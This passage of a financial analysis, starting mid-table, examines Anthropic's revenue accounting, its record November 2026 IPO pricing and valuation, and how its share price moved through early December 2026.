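| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $15.9 billion | $15.3 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Revenue compared with OpenAI's | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Compute and infrastructure, share of revenue | 58% | 62% | 64% | 79% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
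| Operating margin | –3.3% | –3.6% | –3.7% | –4.6% |
| Capital raised (to June) per dollar of annualised revenue | $2.08 | $2.21 | $2.31 | $2.84 |

Profit and cash are the same in every column because removing the partners' share lowers revenue and expenses by the same amount. The adjusted margin improves because the same profit is divided by less revenue. Ratios of spending or capital to revenue get worse, by a few percent using the Axios estimate and by more than a third using Dresser's.

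Anthropic has higher quarterly revenue than OpenAI on all of these estimates, and the method does not affect the difference between an adjusted profit and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. The dispute matters more for revenue-based measures of growth and valuation. In September, for instance, Anthropic's annualised revenue appeared to be $25 billion higher than OpenAI's, but Axios calculated that the other method would reduce the lead to $19–21 billion.

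Letters between Anthropic and the SEC's staff may show why Anthropic counts itself as the principal and whether the staff challenged that treatment. Because of its waiting period, the SEC could not post the letters before mid-December, about four weeks after the shares began trading.

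## How public investors priced the company in November 2026

Investors paid $83 a share when Anthropic set its price on the evening of 18 November 2026, 23 days after publishing its prospectus. Trading began the next day. Over the following two weeks, the price ranged from $73.85 to $123.18, although the third-quarter accounts remained the latest available.

### From August to November

In March, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic might list as soon as October. The company was showing prospective investors its second-quarter results in August, but it did not publish its S-1 until 26 October. The SEC's 21-week review probably accounts for most of the wait. If the review had taken 14 weeks, the top of Gibson Dunn's range, Anthropic could have filed publicly on 7 September and listed around 1 October. Until the SEC releases its letters, outsiders can't tell whether the staff had unusually many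 questions or Anthropic was in no hurry to answer them.

People familiar with the plan told Reuters on 22 October that Anthropic would list in mid-November, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Reuters described this as the existing plan, not a postponement. Other companies were postponing their IPOs, mainly because rising interest rates and a sell-off in AI shares and bonds had made good valuations hard to get. The data-centre operator Switch and Anthropic's supplier Nscale had both done so, and Nscale also had to address comments from SEC staff. Two of Reuters' sources said companies also did not want to compete with Anthropic for investors' money.

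Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, as soon as the required 15-day wait after making its prospectus public had ended.

The expected valuation had been falling since September, when it was about $2 trillion. In October Reuters reported that some investors thought $1.5 trillion was possible, and by early November people were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The fall in AI shares may be enough to explain this decline. The third-quarter accounts, published on 2 November, also showed revenue growth slowing from 144% to 47%.

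### The offer, and whether it was the largest

Anthropic opened the roadshow with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling 801,351,354 of them and existing shareholders the rest. Eight days later it set the price at $83, 6% above the top of the range, and increased the offer to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). It also gave the underwriters an option to buy 147 million more, and announced on 20 November that they had used it in full (Anthropic, 2026).

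| | Roadshow, 10 November | Pricing, 18 November | Closing, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $70–78 | $83 | $83 |
| Sold by Anthropic | 801 million | 956 million | 1,103 million |
| Sold by existing shareholders | 24 million | 24 million | 24 million |
| Total shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Value | $57.8–64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

At $83, the original 825 million shares would have brought in $68.5 billion. The larger offer added $12.9 billion and the underwriters' option $12.2 billion. Anthropic both raised the price and sold more shares, so demand during the roadshow must have been strong.

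Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. That brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Selling shareholders, whom Dina identifies as co-founders, received about $2 billion. The company received the remaining $117.6 billion, before fees, about twice what it would have received from the offer it described at the start of the roadshow.

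The IPO was the largest on record, both before and after the underwriters bought extra shares. CBS News compared the initial totals, $81.3 billion for Anthropic and $75 billion for SpaceX in June. The final totals were $93.5 billion and $85.7 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic's lead was 8% on the initial totals and 9% on the final ones. The totals need to be from the same stage, because Anthropic's initial total was smaller than SpaceX's final one. Some articles called the offering a $107.3 billion IPO, but that figure includes the private sale.

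### What $83 a share meant for the whole company

The IPO price of $83 per share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), an Associated Press story. The shares closed 17% higher a day later, but Bhuiyan (2026) gave a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

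The two figures use different share counts. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at a price of $96, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The same page lists 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which doesn't match that market value and may cover only one class. The $1.5 trillion figure implies about 18.1 billion shares. It appears to be a fully diluted valuation, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later, for instance to employees with options or holders of convertible notes. The table applies both share counts to the main prices since the roadshow.

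| | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | $70.00 | $0.93 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Top of the range | $78.00 | $1.03 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.48 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.29 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
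| Lowest price up to 2 December | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 3 December | $119.68 | $1.58 trillion | $2.16 trillion |

Valuations in private funding rounds usually count every share a company has promised, so the IPO's fully diluted value is the figure comparable to the $965 billion valuation in the May round. On that basis, IPO investors paid 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with the 21 times run-rate revenue that investors paid in May.

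The $1.5 trillion valuation probably includes the money that Anthropic was raising at the time, about $105 billion before the underwriters used their option. Subtracting it leaves roughly $1.4 trillion, about 45% more than in May, which is even closer to the 44% rise in annualised revenue. Growth in sales therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase, and public investors seem to have paid about as much per dollar of revenue as private ones had, even after seeing the accounts.

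### Why the first day says little about the business

Anthropic's first trade, at $111.50, was 34% above the IPO price. SpaceX had opened only 11% higher, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. But within about half an hour Anthropic's price had fallen to about $97, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). It closed at $97.17, a first-day gain of 17%, compared with 19% for SpaceX.

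Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which was $28.50 above the offering price. A jump that large suggests that the company sold its shares too cheaply, but it could never have collected the full difference, because few people were willing to pay $111.50. The difference came to $23.5 billion on the 825 million shares first offered and $32.1 billion on the 1,127 million finally sold. At the closing price, the difference on all the shares sold was $16 billion, and three trading days later the shares were below the offering price.

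Some of the rise was by design. Underwriters usually set the price below what they expect the shares to trade at, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) explains. This rewards investors who commit to buying before there is a market. Unofficial trading before the listing had pointed to a gain of 27%, or a price of about $105. The shares opened slightly above that level and closed below it.

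The price also reflected trading in only a small part of the company. The IPO shares were about 8.5% of the total, and most other holders could not yet sell. Employees, however, could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). With so few shares available, eager individual investors may have pushed the price up. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offer for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and anyone who wanted more had to buy in the market.

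The share price was still unsettled after the opening. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares hovered around $86 on Friday 20 November. Global stock markets were falling too. Dina listed several causes unrelated to Anthropic's accounts, including the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might make it harder to get new data centres approved. Bloomberg also pointed to Apple's plans for its own AI agent.

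On Monday Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose nearly 30%, but Anthropic's did not rally. On Tuesday 24 November they fell below their IPO price of $83 for the first time, reaching $76 by midday. Inquisitr found no clear cause. The analyst Dan Ives thought investors were moving money into other companies' shares. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes another analyst, who called the decline "the real price discovery".

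The underwriters may have had less power than usual to slow the fall. Banks commonly sell about 15% more shares than the basic offer contains. They obtain the extra shares by buying them in the market if the price drops, which supports it, or by using an option to buy them from the company if the price rises. Anthropic's banks had used the whole option by 20 November, so they would have had few shares left to buy in the market when the price fell below $83 four days later.

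The decline isn't necessarily better evidence than the rise. In the first week, investors valued the same business, with the same accounts, at about 20 to 30 times its annualised revenue. A swing that large reflects the supply of shares and investors' mood more than how well Anthropic uses its capital.

### What buyers and critics said they were pricing

Buyers most often cited scarcity. Reuters found in October that many large investors saw Anthropic as one of the few ways to own part of a technology they could not ignore. OpenAI was still private and now planned to list in 2027. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Altman has a reason to talk up demand because he will soon have shares to sell, but the order book also suggests that demand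 was strong. Anthropic sold 37% more shares than it had first offered, at a price above its range, in a month when other AI companies were cancelling their listings. Commentators in January had expected the first lab to list to have this advantage.

Some of the buying did not depend on investors' opinions of Anthropic. Index funds have to buy whatever their index contains, and the research firm Intropic estimated that they might buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought in the private sale, had reasons to invest as Anthropic's suppliers, just as Amazon and Nvidia had reasons to invest in OpenAI's March round as suppliers to OpenAI.

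Professional opinion was favourable. Needham, an investment bank, began covering the shares on the first day with a price target of $150. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) counted 14 analysts recommending buying and three recommending holding by 2 December, with an average target of $131.09. Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive when the price fell below $83. ARK Invest, a fund manager known for bets on new technology, bought $90.8 million of shares around the first day. Its founder, Cathie Wood, spoke of "climbing a wall of worry", a market expression for prices that rise despite widespread doubt.

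Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that having raised almost $120 billion "positions us really well", but critics saw the need for such sums as a problem. Reuters reported that the fall in the share price had added to concern about spending on computing infrastructure, which rising interest rates could make more expensive. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October to warn that the IPO might bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

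The research firm New Constructs was far more pessimistic. It wrote in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $8 a share fully diluted, which is less than a tenth of the IPO valuation. That is only $12 billion more than the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September, so before debts, a business with annualised revenue of $67.8 billion would be worth almost nothing. An investor who doubted Anthropic's efficiency could reach such a figure by assuming that computing costs will absorb whatever customers pay. But the estimate was a worst case, and the shares have never traded near it.

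Buyers hardly mentioned efficiency as a reason to invest. Neither the large investors Reuters described nor Wood or Ives, in the remarks quoted at the time, mentioned low spending, the cost of computing or a comparison with OpenAI's losses. Short quotations leave out most of an analyst's reasoning, and a price target depends on some forecast of margins, so efficiency may still have influenced their valuations. But the lead investors didn't mention these reasons in February or May either.

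The postponed listings of Switch and Nscale are a better argument that investors cared how much capital a company needed. Both companies provide data centres and computing capacity, which require large amounts of money before they earn much. Anthropic rents most of its capacity and had $131.9 billion in hand. When interest rates rose, investors turned away from data-centre companies but were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares. This looks like a preference for a lab that leaves the building of data centres to others, but Anthropic was also growing far faster than most companies and had no listed rival of its kind. Investors who wanted thrift would also have had some reason to keep the offer small. Instead, they bought a large one, which raised Anthropic's total capital to about $259 billion, or $3.80 per dollar of annualised revenue, up from $2.08 in June on the same revenue.

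### The training delay and the price since

The shares rose roughly 11% on Friday 27 November, recovering to about $92. On Monday Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). It was also moving more than 100 further employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

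The rise coincided with other news that could explain it, so it is weak evidence that investors were rewarding restraint, or even that they did not mind a slower pace. MSCI, which compiles widely followed stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its main ones after that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. The shares were more than 3% higher before the market opened, and EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) connected the rise to the index. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Investors who believed them may have concluded that the company's models were further ahead than they had thought.

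The delay also wouldn't save much money, because Anthropic owes its largest cloud suppliers minimum payments. We can conclude only that the announcement did not frighten investors away. Amodei had said that the pause could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. A long pause would be a harder test of investors' confidence, because Anthropic's sales depend on having models that customers prefer.

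The shares kept rising, closing at $111.78 on 2 December and reaching a record $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). EconoTimes gives $119.68 as the 3 December close but published the figure at about 1 p.m. in New York, three hours before trading normally ends, so it is safer to treat it as a midday price. At $119.68, the shares were 44% above the IPO price and the company was valued at about 32 times annualised revenue.

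That week's news was about what Anthropic's models could do. The company said that an internal version of Claude had discovered new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some encryption, and large technology companies called for a faster move to codes that can withstand quantum computers. Shares in other AI businesses had also been rising. In the week to 2 December Anthropic gained 34%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity, gained 23% and 18%. Those two companies need far more capital for each dollar of sales than Anthropic has used so far, yet investors bought all three, which suggests that much of the rally reflected a renewed appetite for AI in general.

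Up to 303 million restricted securities, more than a quarter of the number sold in the IPO, could become eligible for sale on 15 December. Moadel noted that investors who doubted the rally also pointed to a $75 million sale by Anthropic's finance chief and to the 180-day lock-ups, which end around mid-May 2027. If index funds and new investors absorb these shares without a large fall in the price, scarcity will have contributed less to the price than it seemed to in November.
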